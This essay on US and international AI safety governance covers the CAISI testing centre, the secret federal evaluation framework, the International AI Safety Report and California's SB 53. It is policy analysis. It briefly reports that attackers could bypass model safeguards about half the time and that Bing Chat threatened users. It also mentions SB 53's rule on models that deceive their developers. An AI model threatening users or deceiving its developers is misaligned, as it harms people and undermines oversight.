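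Their guest, the Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar, said many cybersecurity experts who had seen the researchers' report thought the government had overreacted, because other models could do some of the same things.

CAISI seems to have tested the model only days earlier. Transformer reports that the results had little influence on a decision that presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over. The United States took its most drastic action against an AI company after a warning from the head of another company, even though it had expert testers with access to the model.

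The ban may also make the voluntary review harder to run. A developer that shows the government a worrying model early now has reason to fear suddenly losing its customers. But a company might prefer to hear the NSA's objections before launch rather than face a ban afterwards. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic would affect companies' compliance.

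### What CAISI had to stop publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. One of those officials was national cyber director Sean Cairncross, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing its findings within government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

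The pause was partial. CAISI later published the Kimi K3 results and an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that came out a week after the Journal's story. Both models were Chinese, so neither report warned the public about a model an American company was preparing to release.

Even CAISI's reports on Chinese models became narrower, according to Khanna (2026). Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick in August that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in those models. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI was to study the subject and publish its evaluations "as appropriate".

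CAISI was badly placed to resist. In April the White House had removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head.

### A framework that only insiders can read

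The administration finished its voluntary framework on time and arranged to discuss it with industry on 4 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the administration would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still not public in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

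The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government released 132 pages in mid-September, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that they revealed very little. The administration later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still not public as of early November.

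### How much should be secret?

Some secrecy is easy to defend because it keeps criminals from learning about unrepaired flaws and keeps test questions out of training data. If developers knew the exact threshold, they could also tune a model to score just below it. The order provides confidentiality and intellectual property protection for companies because they are handing over their most valuable product before launch.

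These arguments apply to test questions, unrepaired flaws and perhaps the threshold, but they are much weaker reasons to hide who takes part, how a review works and what happens when a model meets the threshold. In September, 28 organisations used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to publish the framework. The organisations ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, and they accepted that the government might have good reason to withhold some parts.

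The coalition's most practical complaint was that if only the largest companies know the rules, smaller ones can't prepare for a review or object to a rule that favours their rivals. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. The government has a particular interest in reaching them because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

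Secrecy also limits who can use the results. The order tells CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber defence tools. Most of these organisations have no staff cleared to read a classified assessment, so they need a public version to know what to prepare for. Allied governments can read the Kimi K3 report at any time, but they can receive classified material only if the US government shares it.

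That report is probably the best evidence that testers can publish useful results safely. It gives success rates, limits and comparisons, but no attack code. If publishing even that much would be dangerous, agencies could wait until developers had repaired the flaws. Keeping everything secret also carries a security risk. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a government store of model details and cyber threat data would be an attractive target for hackers.

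### Checking the NSA's work

The order gives the NSA's director authority over both the standard and the decision on whether a model meets it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, which the Federation of American Scientists published in October 2026, argues that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch mistakes. The NSA may also want powerful hacking models for its own work, and it was already using Mythos Preview in April.

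The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, independent organisations that work for the government under long-term contracts. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for federal use.

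This is a sensible way to check classified work, though it would slow the process. The assessors would be independent of AI companies but not of the Pentagon, which would appoint them and already funds them. They might find an error in the NSA's tests but be unable to tell the public.

The federation also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for "trusted partners" based on what an organisation does. A regional power company could then check whether it qualified for early access to a model, and outsiders could judge whether officials were choosing partners on merit. This would be easier to adopt than the first proposal, since it wouldn't require anyone to reveal a test or a flaw.

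### A new name and a new Congress

On 29 September Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November it still had no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

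Critics fear that political advisers will soften or withhold the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. The British institute gained influence when one of its leaders also advised the prime minister, but it kept publishing. ABC News reported in November that the American centre had stopped publishing.

In June the House science committee approved a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte that would give the centre a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed, and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST.

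A broader draft from Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million. The centre would also license private auditors. Frontier companies would have to hire one but could ignore its advice. The draft stalled mainly because it would override state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept.

Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Democrats will then take over the majority. Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, has already urged the new Congress to set such standards. A law would make it harder for a president to sideline the centre, but the centre would still need funding every year. Congress established the Office of Technology Assessment by law and later closed it by cutting off its funding.

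## 2023 to 2026: the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is a scientific assessment that all governments can read. Most of them have no staff who can test a frontier model, and they can't see American test results that stay secret. For the report, appointed experts weigh existing research and say how sure they are of each finding, but they run no tests of their own. Countries at the Bletchley Park summit agreed to support the report in November 2023, and Britain asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it.

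### Who controls the text

Bengio has the final say on the report's scope, writers and wording, under rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The governments' nominees only advise him. The UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* names the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as an inspiration for the rules, but Britain left out the IPCC's practice of having governments approve text line by line.

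For each edition, Bengio first appoints the writers (just over 30 for the 2026 edition) and a group of senior advisers. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The team then sends a combined draft to the senior advisers, to companies and civil society organisations, and to an Expert Advisory Panel with members from about 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. A secretariat collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits.

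When panel members disagree, Bengio and the secretariat look for wording that everyone can accept. If they can't find it, Bengio decides. Panel members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still objects can ask for the objection to be noted in a footnote or an appendix.

Governments have interpreted "expert" broadly. In July 2025 the American member was a lawyer at the Commerce Department and the Japanese member was a Sony executive, according to the membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. Many other members were officials. This may be an advantage, because members are supposed to promote the findings at home, and an official can often do that better than a professor. China has nominated a member for every edition, although no Chinese institution belonged to the network of testing institutes.

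Britain still does most of the administration. The secretariat for the 2026 edition had nine people at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The UK government (2025) agreed to keep providing the secretariat until countries settle on a long-term international home. The secretariat has some influence because it advises Bengio on whom to appoint and on how to make the text useful to policymakers. Bengio wrote in the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), that the British government had agreed to give the scientists complete independence.

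Other designs would give governments more control. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that an advisory council approve the panel's final report and be able to change its wording by a two-thirds vote. The aim was to win political support, but a large enough bloc could also have used this power to weaken a finding it disliked.

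The chair's authority mattered in 2026. The United States commented on drafts of the second full report but declined to sign the final version, according to Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026). Bengio called the refusal "largely symbolic", and it is unclear whether American officials disliked the content or were withdrawing from international projects. If the report had needed every government's approval, the United States could have delayed it or bargained over the text. Instead, it came out two weeks before the summit it was meant to inform.

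The drawback is that a government that dislikes a finding can truthfully say it never agreed to it. A disclaimer in the 2026 edition states that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government that supported it. The panel gave "technical feedback only".

### The editions

The project produced five publications in its first 21 months of publishing.

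| Publication | Date | People | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 experts | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI |
| First full report | 29 January 2025 | 96 experts | The same, with more on open-weight models, the environment and global inequality |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | Bengio and 18 writers | New capabilities and what they mean for selected risks |
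| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | Bengio and 13 writers | Safeguards and risk management |
| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | Over 100 experts | "Emerging risks" from the most capable systems |

The expert totals include panel members and advisers, so they overstate how many people wrote the text. The second full report appears to be the latest edition. The Australian government's *First key update* (2025), a web page that officials revised in June 2026, mentions only two updates.

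### How the warning about biological weapons changed

Every edition covers the risk that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, and the wording became more worrying as new evidence arrived.

In May 2024 the interim report found "no strong evidence" that current systems posed this risk. Few studies had compared people using AI with people using only the internet, and their results were mixed. Nobody had tested whether AI helped with practical laboratory work. The report said that future threats were hard to rule out, but a busy official could reasonably have concluded that the problem could wait.

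Eight months later, the first full report, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), said that language models could write detailed plans for making biological and chemical weapons, "improving on plans written by people with a relevant PhD". The main reason for the change was OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models. Evaluators rated its plans above those of PhD-level experts 72% of the time. They preferred its laboratory instructions to the experts' 80% of the time, up from 55% for GPT-4. o1 also identified errors in laboratory plans with 73% accuracy, compared with 57% before. OpenAI raised its assessment of the biological risk from "low" to "medium".

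All of those figures came from OpenAI. The report marks sources from AI companies with an asterisk, and much of the new evidence in this passage has one. It notes that OpenAI hadn't tested whether o1 helped novices, and that nobody had published a test of novices doing laboratory work with a model's guidance. It also notes that making a weapon takes materials and practical skill as well as a good plan, and that much of the relevant research is classified.

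In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in the First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* that AI "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons", but called the evidence "limited and contested". One new study had found that language models could troubleshoot virology experiments better than 94% of the experts tested.

The update also drew on decisions by three companies. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI gave similar reasons for its safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after judging the model's technical knowledge to be an early warning sign.

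On the day of the update, its chair and lead writers, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, published a more alarming version in Transformer, titled *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They wrote that models with advanced scientific abilities "could now assist in developing biological weapons". The difference between "could soon" and "could now" would matter to a minister deciding whether to pay for DNA screening this year or next. The update was probably the better guide to the evidence, since it included the caveat that many of the studies lacked peer review or independent replication.

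In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stated that scientific advances had "heightened concerns" about biological weapons. It also reported that several companies had added safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that new models would "meaningfully help novices".

| Edition | What it concluded | Main evidence behind the change |
|---|---|---|
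| May 2024 | "No strong evidence" of the risk from current systems | A few studies with mixed results |
| January 2025 | Models can write better plans than PhD-level experts | OpenAI's tests of o1 |
| October 2025 | AI "could soon assist" weapon development | Virology study and three companies' precautions |
| February 2026 | "Heightened concerns" | Companies couldn't rule out help to novices |

This change is due partly to better models and partly to a different standard of proof. In 2024 a lack of evidence was mildly reassuring, but by 2026 the companies' inability to rule out the danger had become a warning. That caution is sensible for a risk that could kill a great many people, but companies might also fail to rule out a danger because their tests are poor. Readers need to know how thorough the tests were, and the companies that ran them know most about that.

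None of these statements includes a probability. Readers have to infer how worried the experts were from phrases such as "could soon", and two ministers could easily reach different conclusions. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey of biosecurity experts at least produced numbers that officials could compare with the cost of a safeguard.

Although companies had strengthened their protections, the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that skilled attackers could still bypass models' safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. An official who read only about the stronger protections might have felt safer than the evidence justified.

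### What the updates gained

The first full report was already out of date when it was published. The writers finished it on 5 December 2024, 55 days before publication. In between, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, which did far better than any earlier system on several of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. It also did well on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio and many other experts had recently thought out of reach.

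Bengio added a chair's note at the front, in which he described the results and told readers to remember that AI had advanced since the experts wrote their risk assessments. A chair with authority over the text can add such a note quickly. Under the climate panel's rules, governments would have had to approve a late addition to the summary.

A note could not cover developments during the rest of the year, though. Bengio wrote in October that important changes could happen within months or even weeks, too fast for one annual report. Reasoning models, which were new and of uncertain importance in January, had millions of daily users by October. In a year, the longest software tasks that the best systems could finish with a 50% success rate had grown from 18 minutes to over two hours.

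The two full reports came out 370 days apart. The First Key Update cut the longest wait for new findings by 30%, to 259 days. If the length of tasks that AI can finish doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of 3.3 in 370 days and 2.3 in 259 days. Between the two full reports, the newest available text on capabilities was about 107 days old on average; it would have averaged 185 days without the update.

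Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections in May 2025, and the First Key Update covered that decision a little under five months later. Without the update, readers of the series would have waited more than eight months. Five months is a real improvement, but still too slow for an emergency. By comparison, Britain's AI Security Institute gave ministers its assessment of Mythos Preview in eight days.

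The updates were faster partly because they covered less. The first dealt with capabilities and a handful of risks, and the second with safeguards, so they offered nothing new to readers interested in copyright or the environment. There was still a delay between gathering the evidence and publishing it. For example, some test scores in the October update dated from August.

Most of that gain has since been lost. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report said that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By November METR estimated that the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, although it used a looser standard, a 50% success rate. The report also came out two months before Mythos Preview, so an official who relied on it that autumn would have missed the year's most important development in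 AI and cybersecurity.

### What the report leaves out

The interim report covered only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of tasks. It excluded most of the specialised systems that choose job applicants, steer cars or guide weapons. Bengio acknowledged that such systems can do serious harm, but said the team had little time and chose the type of AI that was advancing fastest and that researchers understood least. He remained confident in that choice.

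In a note at the end of the report's interim edition, Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's panel member, asked for more on education, democracy and the spread of information, and for a discussion of how regulation could reduce the risks. He considered the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. In a separate note, he complained that the tone was "excessively negative" and might persuade policymakers that the outlook was bleak whatever they did.

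The first full report partly met such requests. It had a new section on open-weight models and a longer one on the gap between countries that develop AI and those that don't. Its key findings ended by stressing that people's choices would determine AI's future, but the interim report had made much the same point, so Seoighe may not have found this much of a concession. The report also continued to avoid policy recommendations, as the rules require. It could still describe how different regulations work without recommending any, and ministers would probably find that useful.

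The second full report, in 2026, narrowed the scope again. It concentrated on risks at the frontier of AI's capabilities and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage as separate subjects. Bengio explained that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that the report should complement the UN's scientific panel, which he also co-chairs. This division of work is reasonable if the UN panel covers the missing subjects well, though an official who wants the whole picture now has to read two reports.

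### Who the authors are

Bengio chooses the writers, and he has strong opinions. In July 2026 he said that science could not currently guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A sceptic might suspect him of appointing people who agree with him, and several of the 2026 writers do work at organisations that focus on the dangers of advanced AI, such as Apollo Research and SaferAI.

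The rules address this concern by requiring a breadth of views and making the contributors' names public. The 2026 list gives some evidence of that breadth. It includes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, well-known critics of dramatic predictions about AI, and Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that people could lose control of it. Two senior advisers came from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Some imbalance is hard to avoid, because organisations that worry about a risk also tend to produce much of the research on it. But one person still decides the final wording, and outsiders can't see which comments he rejected.

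Bengio kept AI companies out of the interim report to prevent conflicts of interest, then invited them to submit evidence for the next edition because they do much of the relevant research. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed the first full report, and OpenAI joined them for the second. None of the listed writers worked for a frontier AI company. Letting companies review the report but not write it seems a fair compromise, because they can correct mistakes about their own models without drafting the assessment of those models' dangers.

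### Whether agreement hides disagreement

Reports by large groups tend to become vague because vague sentences are easier for everyone to accept. To counter this, the International AI Safety Report describes disagreements openly. According to the first full report, some experts thought a loss of control over AI was implausible within the next several years, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm could be so severe.

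That is honest, but it doesn't help a minister much, because she can't tell whether most experts or only a few hold the first view, or which experts have studied the question most closely. The statement that further progress could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid" is even weaker, because almost no outcome could prove it wrong.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues tried to give policymakers a more specific idea of the possible outcomes by adding scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. The forecasts are probably more useful, because the OECD didn't say how likely each of its scenarios was.

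The published reports show little use of the system for recording dissent. Seoighe was the only panel member with a note in the interim report, and neither full report has a separate section for differing views. Perhaps the later drafts satisfied everyone, or perhaps members saw little point in objecting to a text that didn't commit their governments to anything.

### Citations and decisions

Governments have helped to publicise the report. Ministers from South Korea, France and India wrote or co-wrote forewords before their countries hosted AI summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and there was a new edition to discuss at each summit. British ministers contributed to every full edition. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) presents the first full report to Australian readers and names the Australians who contributed.

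The report has also given officials some shared language. It described the "evidence dilemma" in January 2025, and the UN panel used the same idea in July 2026. Bengio leads the report and co-chairs the panel, so the panel's use of the idea is little evidence that anyone else found it persuasive.

It is much harder to find a decision that a government made because of the report. One reason is that the report makes no recommendations, so nobody can count how many a government adopted, as they could with the American commission on AI and national security. The timing is another reason. In April 2026, British ministers based their warning to companies on the AI Security Institute's tests of a particular model. When Andy Burnham explained his intervention that November, he credited the institute and his conversations with the heads of AI companies. The institute hosts most of the report's secretariat,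 so the report may have influenced the advice he received, but there is no public evidence that it did.

Bengio thinks the report has had a broader effect on the debate about AI risk. He told TIME that opinion and theory had driven that debate in 2023, and that people were now having "a much more mature discussion". But he is not a neutral judge of his own project, and three years of better models and real incidents would have changed the debate anyway. The report probably helped most in countries whose governments had no AI specialists to ask.

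The first full International AI Safety Report is 298 pages long, according to Global Relay's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key*, so few ministers will have read it all. Most will know only the executive summary or whatever an adviser chose to tell them.

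## 2023 to 2026: people and reports that carry evidence to lawmakers

Legislators have even less time for long reports than ministers do. They may vote on hundreds of bills in a session, on subjects from water rights to policing, and few have a scientist on their staff. They rely heavily for their knowledge of AI on evidence brokers, the people and organisations that select research findings, explain them in plain language and bring them to decision makers.

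Before lawmakers vote, a broker may choose the question, summarise the research, answer follow-up questions and supply draft wording for a bill. These tasks give brokers some power over the result. An accurate summary can still omit a finding that would have changed a vote, and whoever drafts a bill has to settle many details that no study covers.

Brokers seem to make a difference. In a randomised experiment published in 2021, Max Crowley and colleagues connected some US congressional offices with researchers on child and family policy. Those offices then used research more in the bills they introduced than the control group did, though this doesn't prove that the bills were better.

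### California's year between two bills

On 29 September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to assess them for catastrophic risks, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but he objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models and wasn't based on evidence about where AI was heading.

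He then asked three people to advise him: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. Their working group relied on published research, company documents and historical cases, such as the tobacco industry hiding what it knew about smoking. The group did not run its own tests.

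The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and received more than 60 comments. Academia, business and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them. Some respondents thought the comparison with tobacco was unfair because AI companies already publish safety reports. Others doubted that California had the expertise to regulate AI.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June. They kept the tobacco case but strengthened their warning against using computing power as the only test of which models to regulate. They also updated the evidence, covering Anthropic's extra protections for Claude Opus 4 within 26 days, far sooner than the International AI Safety Report did.

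Newsom had asked about generative AI in general, but the group concentrated on frontier models. It left out jobs, the environmental effects of data centres and many kinds of misuse. It also declined to argue for or against any bill, so Wiener, legislative staff and the bill's three sponsors, among others, had to turn its principles into law. In California, sponsors are outside groups that champion a bill and often help to write it.

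Wiener already had a bill, SB 53. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) describes the February version as largely a whistleblower bill, without SB 1047's reporting or auditing rules. By 8 July, three weeks after the final report, the bill required published safety plans and incident reports. On 16 July, staff proposed further changes based on the report, including yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

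| Step | Date | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047 | 29 September 2024 | – |
| Working group's draft | 18 March 2025 | 170 |
| Final report | 17 June 2025 | 91 |
| Committee considers amendments based on the report | 16 July 2025 | 29 |
| Amendments narrow the bill | 5 September 2025 | 51 |
| Legislature's final vote | 13 September 2025 | 8 |
| Newsom signs SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 16 |

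The process took exactly a year, and the experts' work took 261 days of it. The former Office of Technology Assessment needed one to two years for a full study. A legislature that commissioned such a report before its first bill, instead of after a veto, could have a law considerably sooner.

### What survived from the report to the law

Legislators copied some of the group's principles almost word for word into the opening of the law, but the binding provisions follow the report less closely.

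| Working group's advice | SB 53 as signed | Link to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Make companies more open about safety practices and tests | Large developers publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments | Strong, though SB 1047 had a similar idea |
| Combine compulsory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users | Developers report within 15 days, and the public may report too | Strong |
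| Keep thresholds adjustable | The Department of Technology recommends changes every year | Strong |
| Protect whistleblowers, perhaps even when a company has broken no law | Covers employees who manage the most serious risks | Partial, and already in the bill before the draft |
| Encourage independent evaluation and protect outside researchers | Companies describe how they use outside assessors | Weak |
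| Don't rely on computing power alone, and avoid generic measures of company size | Covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with stricter duties for firms with revenue above $500 million | Contradicts the report |
| No recommendation | Plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster | None, since it came from SB 1047 |

The group's work shows most clearly in the rules for adjusting thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues recommended asking how early a company can know that a rule covers it, how easy the threshold is to measure, and whether outsiders can check. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the department to consider all three.

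But the department can only advise, and its first recommendations aren't due until 1 January 2027, 15 months after Newsom signed the law. At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow about 18-fold in that time. The July version of the bill would have let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but now the Legislature has to pass another bill to change it.

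Independent evaluation fared worst. The working group had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as key ways to make AI companies more transparent. The Legislature repeated the group's sentence in the law but left out "third-party evaluations". Its September amendments had already removed the audits planned for 2030. They also took contractors out of the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

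The same amendments made the law less useful as an early warning. The July version would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights. Under the final law, a theft counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury. The working group had recommended starting with a narrow list of reportable harms so that officials wouldn't be overwhelmed by reports, but it seems odd to leave out the theft of a frontier model. Developers must still report a model that deceives them in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been hurt.

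Both sides quoted the experts. Anthropic supported the bill as a way to put the experts' motto, "trust but verify", into practice. Three trade groups that wanted changes cited the experts' warning about company size and argued that the bill should also cover dangerous models from small developers, according to the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53* (2025). The trade groups had a point, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a powerful model with a fairly small staff. But a bill that burdened start-ups would have been harder to pass.

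California might well have adopted safety plans, whistleblower protections and incident reports without a working group, since New York's legislature passed a similar bill with all three in 2025. Committee staff credited the group with two features that New York's bill lacked: a transparency report for each released model and an internal channel for employees' concerns.

The report's main effect was probably political. Newsom had vetoed one bill for lack of evidence, and it would have been awkward to veto another that followed his own experts' advice. Senator Scott Wiener's office said in its publicity that SB 53 enacted the group's recommendations. Wiener was more careful at the Assembly privacy committee's September hearing, where he said the bill incorporated "aspects" of the report, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*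 (2025). The committee approved the bill 12 to 1.

SB 53 is also a documented case of the International AI Safety Report informing a government decision. Bommasani and colleagues took most of their account of AI's abilities and risks from the January 2025 edition, and committee staff quoted its passage on the evidence dilemma to legislators. The law names AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as possible catastrophes, in almost the same words the working group used to summarise that edition. Newsom signed the law eight months after the edition appeared.

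Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is a fair criticism, and the missing audits would have partly addressed it. Fining companies for breaking their own safety frameworks has a further weakness. The law sets no particular safety standard, so a company whose framework promises little has few commitments it could be fined for breaking.

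### Fellows and briefing offices

California's working group finished in June, but legislators kept changing the bill until September. Legislators still have questions in those last weeks, and a technical fellow is well placed to answer them. Fellowship programmes pay scientists and engineers to work in a legislature or government agency, usually for a year or two.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) placed its first seven fellows in Congress in 1973. By the early 2020s it was placing more than 200 a year, mostly in federal agencies. TechCongress, which specialises in technology, started with two fellows in 2016 and has since placed more than 100. California has run its own science fellowship since 2009, starting with ten fellows in the Legislature.

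A fellow can suggest a subject for a hearing, explain a new paper the same afternoon and help write an amendment. But Congress has 535 voting members, so most offices have no fellow. An office with one may come to rely on one person's reading of a disputed field, and it tends to lose that knowledge when the fellowship ends.

Parliamentary science offices serve every member. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989 and partly inspired by the Office of Technology Assessment, has published more than 700 briefings called POSTnotes, usually about four pages long. An adviser or a doctoral student on a three-month placement typically interviews specialists, drafts the text and sends it to outside reviewers. The briefings set out the evidence and the policy options without recommending any.

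These offices have been slower to publish than the length of their briefings suggests. The US Government Accountability Office published a two-page briefing on generative AI in June 2023, about seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The British office published its four-page POSTnote on the policy implications of AI in January 2024, about 14 months after the release. Most of the delay probably came from deciding what to cover, since four pages don't take a year to write. An office could save time by updating a standing AI briefing every few months.

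### The dispute over who pays the fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It paid for the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that recruits and places them.

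Critics argued that one wealthy funder was steering Congress towards speculative catastrophes and away from existing harms, such as biased decisions. They also thought that some remedies popular among people worried about catastrophe, especially licences for advanced models, would protect the leading companies from competition. The funder had given $30 million to one of those companies, OpenAI, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, the president of another, Anthropic.

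Horizon replied that it was non-partisan, chose fellows for their skills and did not direct their work. Its defenders could add that congressional offices choose and supervise their own fellows, and that private money has supported science fellowships for decades. Congress pays its staff much less than AI companies pay engineers, so without outside money many offices would have had to depend on lobbyists for technical advice.

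In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for six AI fellows whom the AAAS had placed in the Senate. These companies had a more direct financial interest in AI law than Open Philanthropy did, although their money reached the fellows through the AAAS, a respected scientific society.

The critics were right that a funder can shape a debate just by choosing which kinds of expert to support. They didn't show that any fellow had changed a bill at a funder's request. The best answer would be public funding, which would let Congress pay for fellows with a wider range of concerns. Until then, congressional offices should at least disclose who pays the people advising them.

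### How much evidence is enough?

Newsom's veto was part of a wider argument about how much evidence governments need before regulating AI. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, later a lead writer of the California report, and 16 co-authors published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They wanted a high standard of evidence for the risks used to justify any "highly committal" policy, meaning one that is costly or hard to reverse.

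*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replied that too high a standard of evidence can prevent governments from ever getting that evidence. Companies disclose what suits them. For example, when Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. A clean record can mislead too, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

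Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI (such as a ban on releasing certain models), from process regulation, which governs how they do it (such as a duty to report incidents). They argue that limited understanding may be a good reason to delay a ban, but is a reason to adopt a reporting rule sooner, because the rule will produce the missing evidence.

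They list 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments and whistleblower protections. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of them by February 2025, and Britain and the United States had each fully adopted one. SB 53 requires about eight of them at least in part, but it omits registration and makes outside assessment optional.

One objection is cost. Casper and colleagues answer that paperwork is a small burden compared with a ban, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to do some of the most demanding things on the list. This argument is stronger for large companies than for small ones, and a compulsory outside assessment costs much more than filling in a form. Critics also fear that reports will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded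 policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence.

They also accused the 2024 article of hiding conflicts of interest. Five of its 17 authors had ties to companies that it didn't disclose. One was Li, who co-founded the AI start-up World Labs. The California report's title page also gives only her Stanford affiliation. The California group favoured public disclosure and legal protection for researchers who find flaws in companies' models, so its advice doesn't seem written to please the industry. Still, both documents should have disclosed their authors' business interests.

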